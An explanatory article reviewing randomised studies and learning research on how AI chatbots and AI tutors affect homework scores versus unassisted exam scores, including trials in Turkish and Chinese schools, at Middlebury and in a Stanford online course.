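# Whether AI tutoring improves exam performance: homework scores and exam scores in controlled studies

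## What the gap between homework and exam scores is

AI tutoring is the use of generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text, code or worked solutions on request, to help a student learn. Some of it uses teaching tutors, which are AI systems designed, instructed or supervised to teach, for example by giving a hint before an answer. More of it uses ordinary chatbots, which are general-purpose assistants that give a full answer to anyone who asks. Researchers studying either kind often collect two scores. One comes from assisted practice, which is homework or other practice on which students may use AI. The other comes from an unassisted test, taken without AI, which measures what students have learned. AI often changes the two scores by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions.

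Most students now use these tools. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 70 percent use AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 68 percent use multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 14 percent use tutors such as Khanmigo. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94 percent of full-time undergraduates in the UK use generative AI to help with assessed work.

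### Homework as practice and as evidence

Teachers set homework to give students practice and to find out what they know. Homework was never a perfect measure of what students know, since they have always copied from friends and had help from parents. But most students normally handed in good work only when they could do it themselves.

A chatbot weakens that connection, because a student can paste in the equations, copy out the solutions and hand in a perfect page whose mark reflects what the chatbot can do. This is homework outsourcing, in which the student has AI do the assignment and so skips the practice it was meant to give. In *The Wrong Test*, Cardoso-Silva (2026) applies to AI a distinction between performance and learning that psychologists made long before chatbots existed. Performance is what a student can do during practice or straight after it, and may be temporary, while learning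 is a relatively permanent change in knowledge or skill that carries over to new situations. Cardoso-Silva, who teaches programming, describes two students who both hand in correct code and would get the same mark under most marking schemes. One let ChatGPT produce the code, while the other struggled with the problem, asked the chatbot specific questions and reworked what came back.

Surveys show students using AI both to get answers and to help with their work in other ways. Common Sense Media found that 63 percent of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork get answers from it in some form, and 25 percent use an answer unchanged. But 77 percent also use it without asking for the answer, for example to brainstorm or to check finished work. In the UK, 12 percent of the undergraduates Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8 percent a year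 earlier. Students reported their own behaviour in these surveys, so the true figures for copying may well be higher. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) report that a majority of the undergraduates they surveyed, at Dartmouth College and elsewhere in the United States, see graded take-home work as increasingly unfair because of the scope for cheating with AI.

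Better homework can also reflect learning. A chatbot's explanation may help a stuck student understand the material, and the student's homework then improves as a result. But the homework mark alone doesn't show whether the student learned the material or relied on the AI. Finding out requires testing the student without the AI.

### The gap in numbers

The homework-versus-exam gap is the effect of AI on homework or practice scores minus its effect on unassisted test scores, with both effects in the same unit:

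gap = (homework with AI − homework without AI) − (exam with AI − exam without AI)

Here "with AI" refers to how students did their homework. Nobody has AI in the exam.

Take an invented example. Two classes start the term equally good at mathematics. One does its homework without AI and the other with it, and then both sit the same exam. The average scores, out of 100, are these:

| Invented example | Homework | Exam |
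|---|---|---|
| Class without AI | 60 | 55 |
| Class with AI | 75 | 50 |
| Effect of AI | +15 | −5 |

The gap is 15 − (−5), or 20 points. The class with AI scored 25 points higher on homework than in the exam (75 against 50), but the class without AI also scored 5 points higher on homework, perhaps because students at home had their notes and plenty of time. The definition removes those 5 points because they have nothing to do with AI.

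A teacher who saw only the homework would think that AI had put the second class 15 points ahead, when in the exam it is 5 points behind. So the gap measures how badly homework marks mislead as a guide to AI's effect on learning. It does not measure harm. The harm in this example is the 5 points lost in the exam, and the same gap of 20 can arise with no loss at all, as a few more invented numbers show:

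| What happens to exam scores (invented) | Effect on homework | Effect on exam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rise, but less than homework | +25 | +5 | 20 |
| They stay level | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| They fall | +15 | −5 | 20 |

In the top row, AI helped students learn, but by less than their homework marks suggest. In the middle row, students learned as much as they would have without AI, but their homework marks are no longer an accurate measure of their learning. Students learned less only in the bottom row. A gap of zero does not prove that AI did no harm, since homework and exam scores could both have dropped by 5 points.

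Studies have found all of these patterns. In one experiment, exam scores rose along with scores on the assisted work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Only some of the students could use AI. Graders rated their essays 0.34 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than the other students' essays. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, the same group scored 0.28 SD higher. The gap of 0.06 SD is too small to tell apart from chance in a sample of this size.

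*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a university discrete mathematics course, where one group of students had an AI tutor that commented on their draft proofs and answered questions. Homework averaged 99.6 percent in that group and 96.6 percent among students without the tutor, but exam scores did not differ significantly. The tutor had little room to raise homework scores, since they were already close to 100 percent without it.

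Exam scores can fall even when homework scores rise. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that homework scores rose by 18 percent and exam scores fell by 20 percent among Chinese secondary students who took up AI. It also cites a Turkish school trial with an exam loss of 17 percent.

### How studies measure the two effects

The invented classes began the term equally good at mathematics. Real students who use AI may differ from the start from those who don't, and a plain comparison of their scores is then misleading. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, which draws on the PISA 2025 survey of 15-year-olds, reports that in most countries, students who do not use chatbots for tasks such as summarising a text or drafting an assignment score higher in science than students who do. AI may have held the users back, or students who were already struggling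 may have been more likely to use it. Family background complicates the comparison further, because non-users tend to come from poorer homes, which would normally go with lower scores. The OECD therefore does not interpret the pattern as an effect of AI.

Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers choose at random which students get AI, so ability, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured, should be roughly even between the groups. At Middlebury, the average grade was 3.67 in the AI group and 3.69 in the control group, which went without AI. Researchers use the control group's scores to estimate what the AI group would have scored without it.

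The comparison depends on what the control group does instead. Contractor and Reyes let theirs search the web and read Wikipedia, so the experiment measures what AI adds to the ordinary internet. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, the control group received the tutor after the second midterm exam, so only two homework assignments and that midterm can be used to compare students who had the tutor with students who did not. After that, homework scores in the two groups were again similar.

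Even a fair lottery leaves some difference between groups by luck. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when luck alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than 5 times in 100. In the mathematics course, the homework difference was significant (3 in 100) and the exam differences were not. This doesn't rule out an effect on exams. With about 74 students in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly a third of an SD in either direction, so an exam gain as large as Middlebury's, or a loss of the same size, could easily have gone undetected.

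#### Points, percent and standard deviations

The same effect can look large or small depending on the unit. On the immediate test at Middlebury, control students answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and AI access added 7.2 percentage points. That is a 13 percent increase over the control average, or 0.28 standard deviations, since one standard deviation on this test was about 26 points.

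An SD is roughly the typical distance between a student's score and the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average, and a gain of 0.28 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 61 percent of it. Researchers like the unit because it lets them compare a five-question quiz with a three-hour exam. Its weakness is that it depends on how much the scores vary. The 20 percent fall in the Chinese schools equals 1.4 SD, but Strömberg and colleagues explain that they average each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, which shrinks the spread to about half that of a single subject. Measured against the spread in one subject, the effect would be about half as large. To calculate a gap, both effects must be in the same unit, because 1.4 SD can't be subtracted from 18 percent.

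#### Being offered AI and using it

About 70 percent of the Middlebury students who were allowed to use AI did so. The 7.2-point gain is an average over everyone in the AI group, including those who did not use it. It is therefore an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of offering AI. This is the relevant figure for a college deciding whether to permit AI, because the college cannot make students use it.

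For a student who fully intends to use AI, the relevant figure is the average gain among students who used it. If the offer made no difference to the 30 percent who ignored it, the whole gain came from the other 70 percent, whose average gain was 7.2 divided by 0.7, or a little over 10 points. Contractor and Reyes make this correction with a regression and get 10.4 points, or 0.41 SD. Simply comparing the users with the control group would bring back the differences that the lottery removed, because the users chose to use AI.

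#### Immediate tests and retention tests

An immediate test comes in the same session as the practice, while a retention test comes days or weeks later and is a better measure of lasting learning. At Middlebury, students took a second test without AI about a week later. Those who had had AI access were still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The original gain had shrunk by almost half in points but only a quarter in SD, because scores varied less on the second test, which had ten questions instead of five.

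Contractor and Reyes had not told the students that a second test was coming, and none reported having studied for it, so it measured what they remembered. The researchers also found no violations of the rules against outside help on the second test, but on the immediate test, students with AI access broke those rules more often than the control group did. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking them reduced the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD.

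An end-of-term exam measures retention less strictly than a surprise test a week after the practice, because students revise for the exam. Revision may make up for some of the practice they skipped.

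## Why help with homework may or may not lead to learning

Skipping practice lowers an exam score only if the student would have learned something from it that revision does not replace. Psychologists have studied practice for over a century, and much of their research suggests that students who have a chatbot do their homework will learn less. But help from a good human tutor leads students to learn more. In Contractor and Reyes's model, AI can increase or reduce learning, depending on what the student uses it for.

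### Doing well in practice without learning

The distinction between performance and learning rests on experiments in which one changed without the other. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of them. In a 1930 experiment, rats that explored a maze for ten days without a reward made many more errors than rats that found food at the end. Once the unrewarded rats also found food, on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to about the same level. They had been learning the maze without showing it. Another experiment showed that more practice can help even after a perfect score. People who kept studying a list of words after they could recall every one remembered more of it, up to 28 days later, than people who had stopped at that point.

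Performance can also improve without much learning. Swimmers who practise one stroke for 20 minutes before moving to the next usually improve faster during the session than those who keep switching strokes, but the swimmers who switch usually retain more. Soderstrom and Bjork conclude that the practice conditions that produce the most errors often produce the most learning. Chatbots are very good at removing errors from homework, so they may also reduce how much students learn from it.

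### Retrieving answers from memory

Recalling something makes it easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. Studying this way is called retrieval practice. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, with no feedback. Each student took a final recall test five minutes, two days or a week later.

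| Share of the passage recalled | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |

Rereading was better than recall for a test five minutes later but clearly worse for later tests. The contrast was sharper in a second experiment, with 180 undergraduates. One group read a passage in four sessions, while another read it in one session and then recalled it in three. A week later the readers remembered 40 percent and the recallers 61 percent, although the readers had gone through the passage about 14 times, compared with three or four for the recallers, and had felt surer of remembering it. The recallers spent longer on the task, since each recall session lasted ten minutes and each reading session five. But the two activities took equal time in the first experiment, and recall still led to better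 results after a week.

Much homework is retrieval practice. A student who solves ten quadratic equations has to recall the method ten times. One who reads ten worked solutions from a chatbot is closer to the students who reread the passage, and one who copies the solutions without reading them has not even studied the method. Strömberg and colleagues suggest this lost practice as a reason for the exam losses in Chinese schools. In a 2013 review of study techniques, John Dunlosky and colleagues rated practice testing highly useful. According to a summary by the Texas Center for Learning Disabilities, they found the most robust benefits when students wrote their own answers instead of recognising the right one, did more practice and spread it over time.

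Roediger and Karpicke's students had just read a short text and could already recall about 70 percent of it. But a student stuck on a homework problem may have nothing to retrieve, and would then benefit little from trying. The five-minute result also suggests that a study of AI tutoring that tests students only at the end of the session could find a gain even if a test a week later would find a loss.

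### Cognitive offloading

Copying an answer from a chatbot is an extreme case of cognitive offloading, which *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines as using physical actions to reduce the mental work a task requires. People do this all the time, for example when they tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture or set a reminder on a phone.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested how offloading affects memory in three experiments with 172 participants each. People copied arrangements of 12 everyday objects from one window on a tablet to another. They could see only one window at a time, so they had to choose between memorising several objects at once and looking back often. When the researchers added a two-second wait before each look back, people looked back less and did worse at copying, but they remembered the arrangements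 better in a surprise test.

Looking back often still harmed memory when people knew that a test was coming and could choose how to work. But when researchers forced people to offload as much as possible, those who knew about the test made up for almost all of the loss. This is encouraging because students usually know that an exam is coming. A student who means to learn from a chatbot's answer can put the saved effort into remembering it, but at home can also put that effort into something else.

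Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is AI making us stupid?* that offloading to AI will harm the specific skills people hand over more than basic abilities such as working memory, which change little even with training. On this view, a student who outsources algebra will be bad at algebra but should not become worse at thinking in general. Skills that people already have may also fade. Cash and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found adenomas, a type of bowel growth, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before they got an AI detection tool. In the next three months, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the tool. Something else may have changed between the two periods, and the study did not test whether students who use AI fail to learn a skill in the first place.

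The harm should also depend on how much of the work the student hands over. A student with a maths problem can have AI submit the answer, read the AI's answer, ask for an explanation along with the answer, or ask only how to begin. Cash and colleagues expect each of these to affect learning differently.

### Explanations, feedback and human tutoring

A student who gets stuck on the second step of a problem can't practise the third, but an explanation right away lets them continue. Immediate feedback also helps, because a student who has misunderstood a method may otherwise repeat the same mistake in every problem and not find out until the homework comes back a week later. An ordinary chatbot can explain and correct within seconds.

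Handing over part of a task can also free working memory for the rest. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, accept this but doubt that students always use the spare capacity to learn. They cite a study in which students who researched a scientific issue with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than students who used a search engine, but their reasoning and arguments were weaker.

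The strongest evidence that individual help can produce learning comes from studies of human tutors. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 randomised trials of tutoring from pre-kindergarten to the end of secondary school. The average gain was 0.29 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.06 SD. Gains were similar in literacy (0.29 SD) and mathematics (0.27 SD). According to EdCentral's summary, the review included only trials whose tests were not written by the people running the programme. An earlier version, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, had put the average gain at 0.37 SD.

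Whether a chatbot could match that figure depends on which parts of tutoring cause the gains. Nickow and colleagues found larger gains when the tutors were teachers or teaching assistants and when sessions took place during school, at least three days a week. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a review of studies since 2021, adds a lasting relationship between tutor and student to this list. It also reports that tutoring programmes often become less effective as they grow, partly because students get fewer sessions and larger groups. A chatbot avoids that problem because it is always available and works one to one.

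But when schools offered on-demand tutoring that students had to seek out, most never used it, and those who needed it most were often the least likely to. Students also have to choose to use a chatbot at home, and it will write their homework if asked, which a good human tutor won't. The 0.29 SD is therefore a reasonable standard for a tutor that teaches and that students use regularly, but it is probably too high for an ordinary chatbot.

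### A model of tutoring and delegation

Contractor and Reyes model a student who has to write an essay and chooses how much effort to put into research (r), such as reading and searching, and into writing (w), such as drafting and taking notes. Both produce knowledge (K). The quality of the essay (Q) depends on the writing and on what the student knows:

K = θ_r r + θ_w w

Q = w + φK

Here θ_r and θ_w are the amounts of knowledge that one unit of research and one unit of writing produce, and φ is how much of the student's knowledge shows in the essay. The student values each unit of knowledge at ω_K and each unit of essay quality at ω_Q, which includes the grade. Effort is costly, and each extra unit costs more than the last. A higher μ makes effort easier. The student chooses r and w to make this as large as possible:

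ω_K K + ω_Q Q − (r² + w²)/(2μ)

One more unit of research produces θ_r units of knowledge. Each is worth ω_K in itself and another φω_Q because it improves the essay. The extra unit of research costs r/μ in effort, so the student stops when r/μ equals θ_r(ω_K + φω_Q). The same reasoning applies to writing, which earns an additional ω_Q because it improves the essay directly:

r = μ(ω_K + φω_Q)θ_r

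w = μ[(ω_K + φω_Q)θ_w + ω_Q]

AI enters in two ways. As a tutor, it raises the return to research from θ_r to θ_r + τ, where τ is the tutoring gain and is never negative. As a writer, it produces an essay of quality Q̄ that the student can submit. Delegation, m, equals 1 if the student submits that essay and 0 if not. Delegating also saves time, which the student values at v, so mv joins the sum that the student maximises. Knowledge and essay quality become:

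K = (θ_r + τ)r + θ_w w

Q = (1 − m)(w + φK) + mQ̄

A student who still writes the essay does the same amount of writing as before but more research, because research is now more productive. For a student who delegates the essay, neither activity improves what is submitted, so ω_Q drops out of both decisions. Research falls to μω_K(θ_r + τ) and writing to μω_Kθ_w. The student still does some of each, but only to learn.

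#### The same student with and without delegation

Contractor and Reyes illustrate the model by setting μ, ω_K, ω_Q, θ_r, θ_w and φ to 1. Suppose also that τ is 0.5, so tutoring makes research 50% more productive, and that the student puts no value on saved time (v = 0).

| | Research | Writing | Knowledge | Essay quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| AI as tutor, student writes | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
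| AI as tutor and writer, student delegates | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 | Q̄ |

Without AI, the student does 2 units of research and 3 of writing, and learns 2 + 3 = 5. With a tutor, research rises to 3 units, each producing 1.5 units of knowledge, and writing stays at 3, so the student learns 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5. If the student delegates, research falls to 1.5 units and writing to 1, so the student learns 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25, which is 35 percent less than without AI, even with the same tutor.

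The change in knowledge compared with having no AI (ΔK) has three parts:

ΔK = A − m(B + C)

A = μ(ω_K + φω_Q)[(θ_r + τ)² − θ_r²]

B = μω_Q[θ_w + φ(θ_r² + θ_w²)]

C = μφω_Q[(θ_r + τ)² − θ_r²]

A is the gain from tutoring for a student who writes the essay, which is 2.5 in the example. B is the learning that came from working to write a good essay, which delegating removes. It equals 3, because without AI this student learns 5 units but would learn only 2 if nobody rewarded the essay. C is the part of the tutoring gain that disappears because the student has less reason to do research, which is 1.25. Delegating therefore changes knowledge by 2.5 − 3 − 1.25 = −1.75. For a delegating student to learn as much as without AI, tutoring would have to double the return to research (τ = 1).

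The student delegates when the benefits are at least as large as the costs:

ω_Q Q̄ + v ≥ μω_K ω_Q[θ_w + φ((θ_r + τ)² + θ_w²)] + (μω_Q²/2)[(1 + φθ_w)² + φ²(θ_r + τ)²]

The left side is the reward for the AI's essay plus the value of the time saved. The right side is the value of the knowledge the student gives up plus the reward for the student's own essay, minus the extra effort it takes. In the example, the right side is 4.25 + 3.125 = 7.375. If the AI can write an essay of quality 7, the student writes their own and learns 7.5. If the AI can write one of quality 9, the student delegates and learns 3.25. In that case the homework is better than it would have been without AI (9 instead of 8), but the student knows less.

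So a chatbot that gets better at writing can turn a gain in learning into a loss, even if it explains things as well as before. If it also gets better at explaining, τ rises and delegation becomes less attractive. Which effect is larger can't be determined from the model alone. At Middlebury, the positive average effect on test scores implies that tutoring outweighed delegation.

The model assumes that τ is never negative, meaning that AI never reduces what students learn from each unit of research. This is a strong assumption, and studies of offloading give a reason to doubt it. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned about a topic from AI spent less time on it and learned less than people who used Google, perhaps because AI had already done the summarising. The model also leaves out forgetting and assumes that students know in advance how much they will learn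 from each choice.

### What each account predicts

| | Retrieval practice and offloading | Human tutoring | Contractor and Reyes's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Homework scores rise and exam scores fall | No gain, because copying involves no teaching | Exam scores fall unless tutoring is very effective; homework may get better or worse |
| Time spent | Less work by the student means less learning | Students may learn as much in less time | Effort rises with tutoring and falls with delegation |
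| Delay before the test | Losses grow | Gains last, at least in part | No prediction about forgetting |
| Type of assignment | Losses are largest where students would have produced their own answers | Gains are largest where students get stuck and have no other help | Delegation costs most where doing the work teaches most |

None of the accounts gives much reason to expect copying to help, so poor exam results among students who copy would not show which account is right. Results from students who ask only for explanations are more informative. Both the model and the research on tutoring predict that these students will learn more than students without AI. If they learn less, AI must be taking over some of the mental work even when it does not supply the answer.

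Time spent on homework is harder to interpret, because a student who finishes in half the time may have copied the work or understood it sooner. A drop in the share of effort spent on writing doesn't reliably indicate delegation either. In the worked example, that share falls from 60 percent to 50 percent with tutoring and 40 percent with delegation. Total effort distinguishes the two, rising from 5 units to 6 with tutoring and falling to 2.5 with delegation.

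Research on retrieval practice is a reason to expect worse results on a retention test than on an immediate one. Losses might also build up over a school year. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that a student who misses this month's practice may find next month's material harder to absorb. But if AI works like a good tutor, the gains should last. The National Student Support Accelerator cites studies in which gains from human tutoring lasted for several years.

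How much students learn with AI homework help should depend more on the type of assignment than on the subject, since human tutors help with reading and mathematics about equally. Having AI solve a problem set removes most of the practice that students learn from. Students have more to gain from AI help with an essay on an unfamiliar topic, provided they still do the reading and writing, because much of the work is finding and understanding information that AI can explain.

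## Trials in real courses with ordinary chatbots

In two trials in real courses, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored higher on the practice problems and lower on the exam. This fits research on retrieval practice, which suggests that students who copy from a chatbot will do worse in exams. Studies of three other courses, which offered students AI, permitted it or required it for one assignment, found no clear effect on exam scores.

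### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand mathematics students at a large high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. *PNAS* published the study in 2025. An earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, covering about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, put away their books and laptops, and sat an exam. Each exam problem used the same ideas as a matching practice problem, so anyone who had understood the practice was well prepared. Practice and exam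 both counted towards the final grade.

The three arms of the trial differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their textbooks and notes but no devices. GPT Base classes also got laptops with a chat window much like ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Tutor classes got the same window and model, but with different hidden instructions.

One of the problems asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base worked like an ordinary chatbot. Its prompt contained the problem and instructions to help the student solve it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students who asked for the answer usually got it. The prompt for GPT Tutor also contained the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps leading to it, and mistakes that teachers expected, such as taking the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3. GPT Tutor was instructed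 to ask what the student had tried, start with small hints and never give the full solution.

The researchers assigned each class to one arm for all four sessions. They had only 52 laptops, so they used a program that randomised the classes within the limits of the timetable. The school places students in ordinary classes at random but does not do so for honours classes, so the main analysis excludes those. It also excludes students who did not complete a survey. That left 320 students in the control arm, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor.

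The trial assigned whole classes, so one disruptive lesson could change the scores of everyone in the room. The researchers allowed for this when they calculated the margins of error, and they adjusted the scores for teacher and for each student's grades in the previous year. Graders from outside the school marked the work. The chatbot was unavailable in five class sessions, for example because the laptops arrived late. The researchers still counted those students in their assigned arm, so the results are intent-to-treat effects.

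| Scores out of 100 | Practice | Exam | Homework-versus-exam gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control average | 28.4 | 32.1 | |
| Effect of GPT Base | +13.7 (48% higher) | −5.4 (17% lower) | 19.1 |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +36.1 (127% higher) | −0.4 (about level) | 36.5 |

The exam effects are −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. The loss with GPT Base could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points. It remained statistically significant in every alternative version of the main analysis, ranging from 3.5 to 6.9 points. The margin of error for GPT Tutor is about 2.5 points either way, so the true effect could be a small gain or a small loss.

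GPT Tutor produced almost twice as large a gap between practice and exam results as GPT Base, but no detectable loss of learning. Students may have scored very high in practice partly because GPT Tutor had the correct answer and told them whether theirs was right, so they could keep trying until they got it.

University students in China showed a similar pattern in a trial by Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye. Li summarised the results for a seminar, in Duke Kunshan University's *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), and *The Answer Machine*, a review published by the Humanitarians AI project, gives more figures. The researchers randomly assigned 583 students in 12 analytics courses to use a Bing-based search engine, ordinary ChatGPT, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to guide students to the answer without supplying it. Each student worked on about 13 practice problems and later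 answered about 13 similar questions in a paper exam without the tools.

Students with ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than the search engine group in practice but 4.18 points lower in the exam, a relative drop of 11.3 points. Li's summary gives the exam loss as 4.18 percent, which equals 4.18 points if the exam was out of 100. Students with the guided version scored 9.23 points higher in the exam than the search engine group and 13.41 points higher than those with ordinary ChatGPT.

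As at Middlebury, the comparison group could search the web. But students given ChatGPT were 3.8 times as likely to use it as students given the search engine were to use that, so many in the search group probably solved most problems unaided. The lower exam scores may therefore come partly from practising with help rather than without it.

#### Multiple-choice and written answers

The loss in the Chinese trial came entirely from selected-response questions, such as multiple choice, where students with ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.7 points lower than the search group. The ChatGPT group did better than the search group on constructed-response questions, which students answer in their own words.

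This result fits poorly with the retrieval-practice account, which predicts the largest losses where students would otherwise have produced their own answers. One possible explanation is that students can copy the letter of a multiple-choice answer without reading anything else, whereas a written answer from ChatGPT contains an explanation, and they may learn something by copying or rewriting it. If so, the effect on learning depends on how much reading the copying requires as well as how much recall it replaces. Students scored higher with the guided version than with ordinary ChatGPT on both kinds of question.

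### Whether students copied the answers

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores because students copied its answers and missed the practice, or because they believed its mistakes and learned the wrong method. Bastani and colleagues used those mistakes to find out which explanation was more likely.

The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Of its replies, 51 percent were correct, 42 percent used a wrong method, and 8 percent used the right method but made an arithmetic error. The error rate varied widely across problems, so the researchers could compare problems on which the chatbot was reliable with those on which it was not.

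Practice scores closely followed the chatbot's accuracy. The researchers estimated that students with GPT Base would score about 36 points higher than the control group on a practice problem that the chatbot always got right, and about 9 points lower on one where it always used a wrong method. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. High school students know arithmetic well and should have caught many of these errors if they were working through the solutions, so the researchers concluded that they were simply copying.

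The exam was the more important test. Students who had learned a wrong method from the chatbot should have done especially badly on exam problems matched to the practice problems it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for wrong methods and only weak evidence for arithmetic slips. Their estimates imply an exam loss of about 3.5 points, roughly two thirds of the total, even on problems where the chatbot never made a mistake. But the margin of error on that figure is about 5 points either way. Copying is therefore the likelier main cause, but the chatbot's errors may still have caused some of the loss.

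The chat logs also point to copying. The researchers grouped students' opening messages on each problem by content:

| Opening messages | GPT Base, session 1 | GPT Base, session 4 | GPT Tutor, session 1 | GPT Tutor, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 38% | 26% | 31% | 13% |
| Asks for the answer | 29% | 36% | 6% | not in the top three |
| Offers an answer of the student's own | not in the top three | not in the top three | 27% | 24% |
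| Asks for help | 8% | 9% | not in the top three | 22% |

By the last session, students with GPT Tutor most often began with their own attempt, while students with GPT Base most often began by asking for the answer. Students also sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13 percent more time with it. The logs don't record what students did after receiving an answer. Some may have studied it carefully, but the practice scores suggest that most did not, because careful readers would have noticed more of the arithmetic errors.

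*The Answer Machine* also reports that students in the Chinese trial who used the guided chatbot, which withheld the answer, spent about half a minute longer on each problem than those who used ordinary ChatGPT, an increase of 49 percent. They exchanged about one more round of messages per problem, and their submitted answers resembled the chatbot's text less closely. Each extra minute of practice was associated with 4.3 more exam points in the guided group, but with no gain in the ordinary ChatGPT group. Students decided for themselves how long to practise, so part of that difference may reflect which students chose to practise longer.

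### What these two trials leave open

The Turkish trial can't show which part of GPT Tutor prevented the loss. GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also had correct solutions and advice from teachers, which GPT Base lacked. The guided version in the Chinese trial used only about 200 words of general instructions that told the chatbot to break the problem down, supply background knowledge, and leave the final answer to the student. It still raised exam scores, so withholding the answer may matter more than problem-specific material from teachers. But the Chinese students were older and studied a different subject, and *The Answer Machine* reports that those who already knew the course material gained more.

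Another limitation is that the Turkish students sat each exam in the same session as the practice, and the trial did not include a retention test. The 17 percent loss might shrink once students revise for an end-of-term exam, or it might grow, since the benefits of retrieval practice tend to show up after a delay. In the Chinese trial, the advantage of the guided version was still present in an assessment some weeks later.

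The Turkish students also practised in a classroom, where a teacher and a member of staff made sure they opened nothing else. Unlike students working at home, they could not spend time saved by copying on a video game, but they also could not take a break and try again in the evening. The school was not typical either, as about 77 percent of the students had two parents with college degrees and 62 percent had a private tutor. Such students may have other ways to make up for lost practice, although Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that private tutoring or earlier grades changed the effect on the exam.

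GPT Base got half of its school mathematics wrong, and current chatbots are more accurate. With one of these, practice scores would probably rise by more than 13.7 points, perhaps by as much as the 36 points estimated for problems that GPT Base always got right. The effect on exams is harder to predict. Students would see fewer false explanations, but they would also have less reason to check an answer or attempt the problem themselves. Despite GPT Base's errors, students did not notice that they had learned less.

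### When students can choose whether to use AI

In the Turkish school, everyone in a class had to attend and sit the exam. In a voluntary course, the offer of a chatbot may also affect whether students keep working. Nie, Chandak and colleagues studied this in *The GPT Surprise*, using the 2023 run of Code in Place, a free online programming course from Stanford University. They randomly chose 3,581 of the 5,831 students still active after the first week and, at the start of the fourth week, emailed them an offer to use a chat page with GPT-4. Nine days later, all students could take an optional four-hour exam.

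| | Offered GPT-4 | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 44.1% | 48.4% |
| Completed the homework in week 6 | 45.2% | 49.8% |
| Average score of those who took the exam | 87.0 | 86.1 |

The offer reduced participation in the exam by 4.3 percentage points (margin of error 2.6 points). Only 14.2 percent of the students who received it used the chatbot before the exam, and 62.4 percent of those users took the exam. For users alone to account for the drop, about 93 percent of them would have had to take the exam if they had not received the offer, but fewer than half of the students in the course took it. The offer must therefore have discouraged many students who never opened the chatbot from taking the exam.

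Nie and colleagues suggest that the offer of GPT-4 made learning to program seem less worthwhile. The announcement described GPT-4 as a tool that makes programming easier, and almost half of the students had joined because they wanted a programming job. Participation fell mainly among students aged 23 to 40 and those with some programming experience, who may have been the most likely to want such a job. This explanation is a guess, but other new features announced in the same way had made students more active, so the fall was probably not a reaction to the email alone. In the poorest countries the pattern was reversed. There, 42.3 percent of students with the offer took the exam, compared with 27.5 percent of those without it, but only 180 students lived in those countries, too few to rule out chance.

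#### How users can gain when the whole group does not

Offering a chatbot can discourage most students and still help the few who accept it. To estimate the benefit to users, Nie and colleagues made the same kind of correction as Contractor and Reyes, and assumed that the offer affected exam scores only through use of the chatbot. They needed the correction because users had already attended more classes than other students before the chatbot arrived.

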